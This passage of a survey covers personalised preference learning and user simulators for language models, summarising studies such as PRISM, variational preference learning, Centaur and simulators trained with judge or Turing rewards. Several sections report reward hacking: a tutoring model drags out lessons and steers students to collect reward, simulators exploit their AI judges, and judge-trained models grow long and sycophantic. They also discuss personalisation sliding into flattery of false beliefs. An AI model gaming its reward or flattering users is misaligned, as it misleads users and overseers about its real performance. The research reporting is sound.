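Researchers who study differences between people need data that link each choice to the person who made it. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on neutral topics, personal values and controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants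 rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" that did not show the numerical score.

Participants agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers matter, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, rating this 54 on average with a standard deviation of 26. Differences also remained when people sent nearly the same message, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

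The ranking of models depended on who rated them. One model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and another rose seven places among those from Africa. When the researchers let a sample of 100 white Americans choose one model for everyone, the population as a whole did slightly better than when a representative sample of 100 chose, but non-white people did worse.

Kirk and colleagues also found that no model was the choice of a majority. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's favourite among four. This figure alone is limited evidence that people disagree, because under Luce's rule a model would also win 45% of such contests if every person preferred it to each of three equal rivals 71% of the time. Differences in rankings between groups are better evidence, though the researchers note that samples of 100 people are noisy.

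PRISM also found that what people said they valued in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. Background predicted some of the topics they raised, but only 11% of the associations the researchers tested were statistically significant. A user model that relied on the survey alone would miss much of what the conversations reveal.

### Stating the context

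The simplest way to give a language model information about a user is to write it down. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues point out that annotators agree on only about 65% of comparisons, partly because the question leaves out context they need. The best answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor or a patient asked it. Pitis and colleagues propose first finding the context, then judging the answers in that context.

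Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in value between two answers in the real context $c$, and let $\hat{\Delta}$ be the reward model's estimate. If the system guesses the context as $\hat{c}$, its error is at most

$$|\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_c| + |\hat{\Delta}_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}|$$

The left-hand term is the error the reward model would make even with the correct context, and the right-hand term is the error added by inferring the wrong context. Suppose a technical answer is two points better for a doctor, and the reward model would estimate 1.5 if it correctly identified the user as a doctor. Instead, it classifies the user as a patient and estimates −1. Of the total error of 3 points, 0.5 would remain even with the correct context, and 2.5 comes from misidentifying the user. Better training on comparisons would fix only the 0.5.

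Pitis and colleagues then tested whether reward models use the context they receive. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. In one example, a student wants an essay on pineapple pizza, either for a nutrition class or for a business competition. A reward model with 7 billion parameters did no better than chance without the context, but was right 87% of the time with it. Further training on such examples raised this to 98.5%. However, models ignored more unusual instructions. When told to rate bad answers highly, the original reward model still favoured the usually preferred answer in 65% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

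A context can also describe a person instead of a single request. The researchers wrote five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo choose between answers as each user would, and then had it infer the profile from some of those choices. Their reward model used the inferred profiles to predict the remaining choices:

| Information about the user | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 64% |
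| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 70% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76% |
| The true profile | 80% |

Results varied between profiles. For one, 32 choices raised accuracy only from 53% to 61%. The test also favours the method, because the same language model acted out the profiles and inferred them, and because each imaginary user's tastes fitted into a short description. Real people's tastes may be harder to summarise.

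### Inferring a person from a few choices

A system can also represent a user with numbers instead of words. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which one neural network summarises several choices by the same annotator as a short list of numbers, $z$. The reward model then scores each answer using both the text and $z$. Compared with ordinary RLHF, the only extra information variational preference learning needs is which choices came from the same person.

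A simple case shows why a few choices can be enough. Suppose 60% of people like detail, 40% like brevity, and everyone picks their preferred kind of answer 90% of the time. If a new user chooses a concise answer, the probability that they like brevity rises from 40% to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1} = 0.86$$

A second concise choice raises it to 98%. The network's task is harder because it must learn from the data which differences between people matter. It outputs a distribution over possible values of $z$, which also represents uncertainty about a user and can be used to select the next comparison to reduce that uncertainty.

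Training balances accurate predictions against a penalty for drawing strong conclusions about a user:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected} \mid z)\right] - w\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z \mid \text{choices}) \,\|\, p(z)\right)$$

Here $q$ is the distribution inferred from the user's choices, $p$ is a standard distribution that contains no information about the user, and $w$ sets the size of the penalty. Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and on two language tasks with conflicting preferences. They report that it predicted preferences 10% to 25% better than earlier methods, including Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributions. Comparing scores between users remains difficult because, as with β earlier, a careless person's choices look like those of someone with mild preferences.

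#### When the user variable stops working

If $q$ is the same for everybody, the penalty is zero, and the reward model can simply learn the average preference. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this happens in practice. Variational preference learning separated two types of user on a toy dataset about pets, but on more varied text, where users cared about qualities such as honesty or helpfulness, it merged all the types into one cluster. The model still had a variable for the user, but it gave each response the same score for everyone, as an ordinary reward model does.

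In the example where people pick their preferred kind of answer 90% of the time, this fallback of ignoring the user gives an average loss of 0.68 per choice, compared with 0.33 for a model that is given each user's type. But early in training $z$ is mostly noise, and Kim and Kim think the reward model learns to ignore it before the other network has learned to extract anything useful from complicated texts.

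They detect the failure by reversing every choice a user made, which creates an imaginary person with opposite tastes. If the summary $z$ barely changes, the system is ignoring the choices. In a working system, they found that the average of $z$ flipped its sign while its spread stayed the same. Their own method therefore adds a term to the loss that rewards this mirror pattern:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\right) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\left(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\right)$$

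Here $\mu$ and $\mu_{\text{swap}}$ are the averages before and after the swap, $\ell$ and $\ell_{\text{swap}}$ are the logarithms of the variances, and $\eta$ weights the second half. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Together with two changes to the networks, this reduced the failure and improved predictions. However, there may be no one whose preferences are the opposite of a real person's. Some people want brevity and others want detail, but few prefer a wrong answer to a right one, and the mirror pattern sets aside as much room for those few as for people who prefer the right answer.

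Other methods give the reward model less freedom. One of them, personalisation via reward factorisation, learns a few basic rewards from everyone's data and describes each user by a set of weights:

$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_k w_{ik}\, r_k(x, y)$$

The recommender systems described above use the same kind of formula. Once the basic rewards are fixed, about ten comparisons are enough to estimate a new user's weights. A user who wants something that the basic rewards don't cover will still get a poor match, however many comparisons they make.

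### Asking the user

An assistant can also ask users what they prefer. Recommender systems have long used this method, called preference elicitation, for new users, before there is any behaviour to learn from. Asking helps most when people differ and their answers change what the system should do. If 60% of users are certain they want detail and 40% are certain they don't, asking lets an assistant satisfy everyone instead of 60%. If everyone is unsure, the same question wastes their time because their answers are close to random.

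The order of the questions matters too. A question that splits users 60/40 provides 0.97 bits of information, where one bit is the result of a fair coin toss. A question about a director whom only 5% of people like provides 0.29 bits. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to start with general questions and narrow down. They had a language model turn written profiles of film viewers into questions, from favourite genres to particular directors. They then deleted the answers from each profile one at a time, starting with the most specific, until it was empty. Reversing this sequence gave them training examples, each pairing a partly filled profile with the question that would fill the next gap.

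A second language model played the viewer. It answered from the full profile, or replied that it didn't know if the profile had no answer. The researchers report that training improved how well the questions recovered the profiles, and that keeping each question next to its answer helped the model avoid repeating itself. The goal was to complete the profile, but that isn't always useful, since someone who wants a film for tonight may need to answer only two questions.

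### Rewarding a model for learning about the user

RL can teach a model to learn about a user during a conversation. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to adapt its teaching to simulated students, some of whom liked hands-on activities and others stories. They place their work in the tradition of AutoTutor, an older tutoring program that adjusted its hints to what a learner seemed to know.

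After every turn, a separate language model reads the conversation and estimates the probability of each type of student. The teacher receives a bonus equal to the increase in the probability of the student's true type, $u^*$:

$$p_{t+1}(u^*) - p_t(u^*)$$

If a question about how the student likes to learn raises this probability from 50% to 90%, the teacher earns 0.4. Asking again earns nothing. Wan and colleagues also tried a version based on the logarithm of the probability, and one that paid for the probability itself at every turn. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared the resulting conversations with those of a teacher trained without a bonus:

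| Bonus | Preferred for personalisation | Preferred for conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in probability | 75% | 40% |
| Increase in log-probability | 74% | 58% |
| Probability at every turn | 63% | 41% |

All three bonuses made the teacher adapt more, but only the log-probability version also improved the conversation. When the teacher was rewarded for the probability at every turn, it predictably dragged out the lesson to collect more reward. A further version rewarded certainty about the student's type, whether or not the guess was right. That teacher sometimes pushed students towards one type, and insisted on hands-on activities after a student had asked for stories.

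Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that bonuses for an increase don't change which behaviour is best, but it applies when the conversation never ends and later rewards count for less. In a lesson that ends, the increases add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so the teacher gains by finishing with an accurate guess about the student even if the guess never helps the student. That may be why personalisation could improve while quality fell.

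The method also requires the student's true type during training, which is easy to provide only with simulated students. All the judges and students were language models. The choice of learning styles is also questionable, because a 2008 review by Harold Pashler and colleagues found little evidence that pupils learn more when teaching matches their preferred style. A model of what the student knows would be more likely to help. The researchers also designed a harder task, in which a fitness adviser must discover five relevant facts among 20 attributes of a user. They report results on this task only for a scripted adviser, which succeeded 88% of the time.

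### A preference model that people can edit

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) returns to user models that people can inspect. When someone chooses one film over another, the films differ in thousands of ways, and an ordinary preference model has no sound basis for attributing the choice to the humour rather than the length of the title. The paper's method uses a language model to list plausible reasons for many choices and condense them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth or suspense. The method then finds the direction in the preference model's numerical space that corresponds to each dimension.

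The researchers tested the method in two preregistered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences in words, for example that they love suspense, and could keep or remove each one. Others could move each inference along a five-point scale from "skip" to "love". The preference model combined the choices with these corrections by minimising

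$$-\sum_t \log P(\text{choice}_t \mid \theta) + \frac{a}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{b}{2}\|\theta - \bar{\theta}\|^2$$

where $\theta$ holds the person's weights on the dimensions, $\bar{\theta}$ holds the weights implied by their corrections, and $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the two penalties.

| Change | Gain in accuracy, dilemmas | Gain in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | 8.1 points | 6.8 points |
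| Adding keep-or-remove corrections | 4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Adding corrections on a scale | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |

Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. Random dimensions are a weak comparison. A standard statistical method that keeps the directions with the most variation, without naming them, predicted film choices about as well as the named dimensions did, and choices in dilemmas slightly worse. Naming the dimensions therefore did not reduce accuracy, but it may not be the main source of the gain.

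Participants preferred the corrected summaries of their tastes in every condition, including the film experiment with keep-or-remove corrections, where the corrections did not improve the model's predictions of their choices. People may like a description because they helped to write it or because it is flattering, so their approval is poor evidence that a user model is accurate.

The researchers also applied the method to chatbot answers, but only to existing data. The dimensions it found, such as conciseness and structure, captured 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 15% for films and dilemmas. Free text has no short list of attributes, which is also a difficulty for the models of bounded rationality.

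### Thin data, stereotypes, flattery and privacy

Most users provide little evidence about themselves. If someone chooses the concise answer in 7 of 10 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for their real rate runs from 35% to 93%. Every method above compensates with what it has learned from other people. This helps users who resemble those people, but it serves unusual users worst until they supply more data. Sun and colleagues add that people change as they gain experience or take on new goals, so old choices may mislead a system even when it has many of them.

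Grundy also used information from similar people, in the form of stereotypes. Suppose 70% of an age group prefers short answers and the rest prefer detailed ones. An assistant that always gives members of the group short answers will be wrong about 30% of them. If it uses the group's preference only as a first guess, and people choose according to their tastes 90% of the time, a single choice of a detailed answer raises the probability that this user prefers detail from 30% to 79%. Stereotyping does most harm when the system can't detect its mistake, either because it never offers the alternative or because it steers the user, as Wan and colleagues' overconfident teacher did.

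Personalisation can turn into flattery when a user's preference concerns what is true. A system can reasonably write short sentences for a reader who likes them, but it should not confirm a false rumour because the reader believes it. A personal reward model trained on approval can't distinguish the two unless developers build in the distinction. They could personalise style, level and topic while holding everyone's answers to the same standard of accuracy. This would not settle the cases Kirk and colleagues raise, such as people who want a chatbot to act human although it may harm them, or people who want it to argue for their side in politics.

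Better user models pose a greater risk to privacy because they need more personal information. To recommend exercise well, Wan and colleagues' adviser needs information about the user's age, finances, personality and injuries. Kirk and colleagues removed names, checked the conversations for personal details and forbade anyone to identify participants, but they still warn of risks because the conversations are so sensitive. A model stored as unlabelled numbers may encode an illness that the user never mentioned, so it isn't necessarily safer than a written profile, where the user can at least find that inference and delete it.

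## Language models trained to imitate users and choosers

A user model helps an assistant adapt to one person, while a user simulator produces the responses a user would give so that developers can train or test another system. Several experiments in earlier sections used simulated students or shoppers, and their results are reliable only to the extent that the simulated people resemble real ones.

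A model can resemble people in several ways. Suppose a chatbot gives someone a recipe that is far too long. A simulator built for plausibility might reply "shorter please", which succeeds if a real user could have written it. A model built for prediction might estimate that 70% of people would choose a shorter version, without giving a reason. A cognitive model would explain the choice, perhaps by how many steps a cook can hold in memory, and that explanation would lead to new predictions, such as that people would mind the length less if they could tick off each step. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, a simulator can write convincing complaints but make them at the wrong times.

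### Simulated callers

In the late 1990s, Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert used RL to train dialogue managers, the part of a telephone system that decides what to say next. In a flight enquiry, the state records which details the system has collected, such as the destination and date. The actions include asking for a detail and reading out flights, and the reward penalises long calls and useless results. RL needs thousands of practice calls, and few callers would tolerate a system that was still choosing at random, so they trained the system on a simulated caller.

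Their simulated caller sampled each response using probabilities estimated from recorded calls. The response depended only on the system's last question, so the caller could ask for Boston and switch to Denver two turns later. Other researchers soon gave simulated callers a fixed goal. By 2007, Jost Schatzmann, Steve Young and colleagues had added an agenda, a list of things the caller still had to say.

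RL learns whatever behaviour earns reward from the simulated caller, even if it would fail with a real one. Suppose a correct booking is worth 20 points and each turn subtracts one point. The system can take three details in one turn and book immediately, or spend a second turn confirming them, which catches every mistake. If the simulation never includes a misheard word, booking immediately earns 19 points and confirming earns 18, so the system learns not to confirm. If the real system mishears each detail 20% of the time, it gets all three right in only 51% of calls. Booking immediately then earns an average of 9.2 points while confirming still earns 18, but the score in simulation doesn't show this.

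In 2005, Schatzmann and colleagues trained dialogue managers on several simulators and tested them on others. A manager trained on a crude simulator could do well with that simulator and fail with a more sophisticated one. They concluded that researchers should not rely on tests that use the same simulator as training.

### Predicting choices from arithmetic

While dialogue researchers needed simulated users who could hold a conversation, psychologists began to test whether language models could predict choices in experiments. In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) investigated where this ability might come from. Commercial language models are trained on psychology papers and possibly on the test questions, so their success is hard to interpret. The researchers instead trained Arithmetic-GPT, a network of about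 10 million parameters, on a million equations such as "0.5*100=+50". The training data included no ordinary text or human choices.

In the best version, the numbers in the sums followed everyday frequencies. English phrases for probability mostly describe chances near 0 or 1, and small payments are much more common than large ones. After training, the researchers froze the network and gave it the expected-value calculations for two gambles. They then used the network's internal numbers, or embeddings, in a logistic regression that predicted how many people would choose each gamble. The table shows how much of the variation in choices several methods explained on choices13k, a dataset with about 13,000 suitable problems:

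| Method | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT before training | 21% |
| Difference in expected value alone | 32% |
| Prospect theory | 52% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, everyday numbers with scrambled answers | 61% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, evenly spread numbers | 69% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, everyday numbers | 71% |
| Neural network trained directly on the choices | 83% |

Learning correct arithmetic helped much more than realistic frequencies did. The comparison with prospect theory is somewhat unfair because the regression could use three embeddings of 320 numbers each, while prospect theory has only a few parameters. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths adjusted the regression's results for this.

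The embeddings also distorted probabilities much as people do. The best-fitting curvature was 0.58, close to the 0.61 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains. The researchers describe the other distortions as a quantitative match too, but these were less close. The loss-aversion coefficient was 1.4, compared with Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25, and the exponents for money were about half of theirs. The researchers are more cautious about the theory, writing that language models "do not directly model human cognitive processes". They consider Arithmetic-GPT a tool for studying what problem people are solving, rather than how they solve it.

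### Centaur

Arithmetic-GPT used very little data about people. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) instead trained a large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on the results of as many psychology experiments as they could assemble. They presented each experiment as a text transcript containing the instructions, then the participant's choices and any feedback in order. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) reports that the collection contained over 10 million trials from about 60,000 participants in 160 tasks.

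The training loss counted only participants' responses, so Centaur learned to predict what people did next and not the wording of the instructions. It predicted new participants' behaviour better than the specialised cognitive models for each task. Binz and colleagues report that it also generalised to experiments with a new cover story, experiments with a changed structure, and a kind of task missing from the training data.

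Researchers disagree about what this success means. Centaur's developers first presented it as a unified model of human cognition, though Pirolli notes that they tempered the claim when the work appeared in a journal in 2025. Pirolli calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of "behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises the related doubt that the results may partly reflect regularities in the dataset.

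For example, if participants repeat their previous choice 80% of the time, a model that has learned only this habit would have an average loss of 0.50 per choice, compared with 0.69 for guessing between two options. It would also work for new participants and new cover stories, even though it ignores the instructions. Tests that change the rules of the task are therefore more informative than tests on new people.

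Prediction without explanation is a drawback for preference learning because it doesn't show whether people want the answer they give or have made a mistake. For example, a developer could use a model like Centaur as a cheap substitute for annotators. The model could predict that most people will call Linda a feminist bank teller, but the developer still wouldn't know whether to treat that answer as a preference or an error.

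### Using RL to explain risky choices

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, tried to get predictions and explanations from the same model. They used choices13k again, with 13,102 problems for training and 1,462 for testing. In one problem, option A pays $27 for sure, while option B has a 90% chance of paying $25 and a 10% chance of paying $92. About 71% of people chose B, which pays $31.70 on average.

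The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it in four steps:

1. The model writes 12 answers to the same problem. Each answer contains step-by-step reasoning, followed by the percentage of people expected to choose each option.
2. Each answer earns $1 - |\hat{p}_B - p_B|$, where $\hat{p}_B$ is the predicted share choosing B and $p_B$ is the real share. It earns nothing here if the two predicted shares don't add up to 100%.
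3. The answer can earn up to 0.5 more for a correctly formatted prediction that comes after the reasoning.
4. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely, and the others less likely.

For instance, predictions of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% for option B would receive rewards of 0.79, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.91, an average of 0.895. Training would strongly favour the answer that predicted 70%, including the reasoning that led to it, even though the reward does not depend on whether that reasoning is true.

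For comparison, the researchers trained the same model by ordinary supervised fine-tuning and by Centaur's method, in which only the predicted percentages count towards the loss. Neither produced reasoning before its predictions. On the test problems, the results were:

| Training | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0694 | 26 percentage points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0144 | 12 points |
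| Centaur's method | 0.0155 | 12 points |
| RL with reasoning | 0.0148 | 12 points |

The differences between the trained models were not significant. An older neural network designed for choices between gambles had done slightly better, with an error of 0.0113. RL took much more computation, and its accuracy depended on the starting model. With the smaller Gemma 2 2B, RL had an error of 0.0526, compared with 0.0162 for supervised fine-tuning. The RL-trained model also failed to calculate expected values in its reasoning.

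#### Whether to trust the explanations

One experiment shows that the reasoning affected the predictions. Zhu, Xie and colleagues removed the final percentages from the trained model's answers and had the untrained model continue from the remaining text. The untrained model's error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212. When the trained model continued from the untrained model's reasoning, its error rose from 0.0148 to 0.0695. However, the researchers removed only the formatted prediction at the end, so the remaining text could still include a statement that most people would choose B. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from that conclusion rather than from an explanation.

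The reasoning also changed when the researchers replaced the human choices with artificial ones. After training on choices that always maximised expected value, the model wrote mainly about expected value. When the artificial choosers always preferred the gamble with fewer outcomes, complexity rose from about the 16th most frequent idea in the model's reasoning to the 6th. But the model still mentioned risk aversion, which had played no part in generating either dataset. The researchers had prompted it to act as a psychological theorist, so it may have produced familiar ideas whether or not the data supported them.

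In a small blind test, 20 volunteers, mostly academics, judged the trained model's reasoning more sensible than the untrained model's in 61.5% of comparisons. This measures how sensible an explanation sounds, which it could do without describing what anyone thought. The data also contain only percentages, so a single explanation may combine different people's reasons for choosing B.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues found that expected value and risk aversion were the most common ideas in the model's reasoning, and suggest that psychologists should pay more attention to rational accounts of choice. The frequency of an idea is weak evidence for this suggestion, because expected value can appear in every answer without improving every prediction. Zhu, Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that RL probably brings out theories already present in the model's training data. A model trained on text from before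 prospect theory would be unlikely to produce that theory. The explanations are best treated as hypotheses that new experiments could test by changing one feature of a gamble and checking whether people respond as the reasoning implies.

### Training a model to write what a user would write

Gambles have only two possible responses, but a user can reply to a chatbot in countless ways. The simplest training method makes a simulator assign a higher probability to what real users wrote. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, also let the model reason before replying. If $x$ is the conversation so far, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the real person's reply, they maximise

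$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log p(y \mid x, z)\right] \le \log p(y \mid x)$$

Training makes the real reply more probable after a given piece of reasoning, and it also favours reasoning that makes that reply more probable.

This objective raises the probability only of the words a person happened to use, even though they could have expressed the same view differently. Someone who wrote "bad idea" might as easily have written "not a good start". Two groups replaced the probability of the exact reply with a score from another language model.

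#### Matching the user's state

*HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) rewards a simulator for inferring the state behind a reply, which it divides into beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and communication style. Suppose a real user responds to news of a wildfire with sympathy for the victims and sarcasm about the government. One simulated reply might capture only the sympathy and another only the sarcasm. A single score for overall similarity could be the same for both, so it would not show which part each got right.

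HumanLM therefore also trains the model on each part of the user's state separately. The model receives a description of the user and the text they are responding to. It then writes several guesses about one randomly chosen part of the state, such as emotion. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, compares the guesses with the user's real reply and scores each from 0 to 1. "Heartbroken for the victims" might score 0.9 and "bored" 0. The model also writes complete replies, with reasoning that combines several parts of the state, and the judge scores how well these match the real reply. RL then trains the model to get higher scores on both the guesses and the replies.

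The researchers tested the method on data from 26,000 users of sites such as Reddit, Amazon and YouTube. When a different judge scored how well the models matched the content of real replies, HumanLM got 13.2 out of 100, compared with 10.4 for the best general alternative and 9.5 for the untrained model. The relative improvement is substantial, but all the scores are low.

In a more convincing test, 111 people each wrote a response to a Reddit post and then compared it with three simulated versions. Participants judged HumanLM's version the most similar in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model and 27.9% for ordinary RL. They rated its similarity 6.5 out of 10 on average. The paper reports inconsistent figures for the share of participants who gave it one of the top similarity ratings (55.9% in one place and 68.6% in another).

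These participants could judge whether the simulator had captured their own view, which an outside rater can only guess. However, they judged one response to one post, so the test doesn't show that the simulator could stay in character through a conversation. It also doesn't show that the inferred states were accurate, because the judge checks them against what someone wrote, and a person can write a cheerful reply while annoyed.

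#### Being hard to tell from the user

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. They give a large language model the user's previous messages, the current conversation and two replies in random order. One reply is from the user and the other from the simulator. The judge gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real reply seems more likely to be human, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

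$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

A score of 4, which means the judge can't tell, gives a reward of 0.5, and scores of 5, 6 and 7 all give 0.67. Without this cap, the simulator learned to produce replies that seemed more human than the real ones, which the researchers regard as exploiting the judge.

They trained Qwen3-8B on chatbot conversations from PRISM and on Reddit discussions, starting from a version that had already learned from real replies. They then showed people a user's history and asked which of two replies that user had written. The figures are the share of times people picked the simulated reply:

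| Training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Real replies only | 49% | 41% |
| Plus a reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Plus the Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

A perfect copy of the user would score 50%, because people couldn't tell the two apart. On Reddit, both rewards brought the simulator close to that score. On chatbot conversations, the other two methods already scored 50%, so 57% was further from a perfect copy, although Wang and colleagues interpret it as an improvement. A score reliably above 50% suggests that the simulator matched people's idea of a typical user better than the real user did, which the cap was supposed to prevent.

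The comparison also doesn't settle whether the Turing reward is better than HumanLM's, because Wang and colleagues borrowed HumanLM's score for similar content but not its separate training on emotions, stance and the rest. A model trained with either method to write like a particular person could also be used to impersonate them. Wang and colleagues identify this risk and recommend watermarks and tools for detecting generated text.

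#### Producing the user's rating

Both methods train a simulator to reply, but training an assistant with RL also requires a reward. Developers usually ask another language model to rate each conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) has the simulator provide the rating instead. A disappointed user often just rephrases the question, so the rating may contain information that the reply leaves out.

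To build this simulator, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT, and asked it to write down what the user was probably thinking at each turn. Each of the 238,636 notes records a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant followed the instructions, whether the user reacted with criticism or praise, and a brief summary of any such feedback. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller Gemma models to write the note and then the user's next message. The simulator was trained without RL, but the assistant that talks to it is trained with RL to raise the average rating in the notes.

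The simulators' ratings had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with those real users gave on 909 separate conversations. The correlation was 0.24 to 0.34 for untrained models of the same sizes, prompted to play the user. Using the simulator's rating instead of running a separate judge cut the computation for training an assistant by more than half.

The benefit to the assistant was less clear. On a benchmark of real requests, a small assistant met 28.8% of the requirements before training, 41.4% after training with the new simulator's ratings, and 40.5% after training with a prompted simulator's ratings. The gap between the two simulators is within the variation between repeated runs, which was up to about one point. Naous and colleagues did not test the assistant with people. The labels were also Gemini's guesses about users, so the simulator may have learned how Gemini portrays disappointed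 users rather than how they actually behave.

### When one language model judges another

That concern applies more widely, because simulators and the language models that judge them learn from similar human text. If both overestimate how polite users are, the judge will reward excessive politeness. A third language model with the same bias may then confirm the score.

Agreement between judges is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. If two judges are each wrong about 20% of replies and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same reply only 4% of the time. If they make the same errors, that figure rises to 20%, and the second judge adds no information. Wu, Choi and colleagues found that two judges from different companies ranked the team's simulators in the same order. This makes it less likely that the ranking reflects a peculiarity of one judge, but both could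 still share the same errors. AI judges can also abandon a choice under mild pressure, as the choice-blindness experiments showed.

Gandhi and colleagues measured how badly such a judge can mislead training. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to continue everyday conversations. In some versions, the reward came from a judge that compared each reply with the real one for similar meaning and complete information. The judge was a copy of the same small model. Two annotators later chose between simulated and real replies in a blind test of 100 samples:

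| Training | Average log-probability of real replies | Simulated reply chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Probability of real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, and rose most when the model could reason before replying, but the model became worse at predicting what people said. Its replies were long and full of unnecessary agreement, which made them easy to recognise as artificial. The judge still gave them credit for completeness, even though it compared each reply with a real one.

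This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, whose judge-trained simulators did better than one trained to make real replies more probable. The studies differ in at least two ways. Wang and colleagues used a much stronger judge, with 397 billion parameters, and limited the reward it could give. They also left out the half of the probability method that directly makes the real reply more probable after the reasoning, because it made training unstable. Their version kept only the reward for useful reasoning, so it was a weaker baseline than the method Gandhi and colleagues recommend.

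Which method does best also depends on the measure. Gandhi and colleagues' preferred method did best on the probability of real replies, HumanLM on matching content and the Turing reward on seeming human. Each method had been trained towards the main measure used to evaluate it. A test with people is a more independent check, but Gandhi and colleagues' test had two annotators and 100 samples, so the differences between the better methods are very uncertain.

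### How simulated users differ from real ones

The most common simulator is still an ordinary chatbot prompted to play a user. Companies train chatbots to be thorough and cooperative, but real users often aren't. Wang and colleagues found that even GPT-5 wrote long, heavily qualified messages when playing a user.

Naous and colleagues measured the difference using perplexity, which indicates how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 3 is equivalent to choosing among three equally likely options. On real users' messages, a prompted Gemma model with 12 billion parameters had a perplexity of 13.4, and the version trained with notes had 3.1. They also compared ten statistical properties of the messages, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The prompted model scored 0.51 and the trained one 0.86. A prompted model with 27 billion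 parameters did no better than the one with 12 billion, so a more capable chatbot doesn't necessarily imitate users more realistically.

A simulator that suits one setting may also be wrong for another. Gemini classified about 14% of the labelled user turns in WildChat as criticism. Naous and colleagues cite a study by Baumann and colleagues in which users of coding agents pushed back 44% of the time. An assistant trained on patient simulated users might do well in the first setting and poorly in the second.

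### Whether a better simulator helps real people

These differences matter only if they affect the assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training the same small assistant with different simulated users and keeping everything else the same. All the simulators used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The simplest was just instructed to play a user with a particular aim. Others started with a real user's opening message or were given a personality trait, such as impatience. The most realistic was trained on real users' messages from WildChat.

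Each training conversation had up to five exchanges. Two language models then scored the assistant from 0 to 10, using the user's aim, which the assistant itself could not see. After training, the researchers compared the assistants on WildBench, a set of real requests graded by language models. They also recruited 283 people, who worked on a piece of writing with two anonymous assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one:

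| Simulated user during training | WildBench | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing chatbot | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| With a real opening message | 59.9% | Not tested |
| With a personality | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Model trained on real users | 68.4% | 58.1% |

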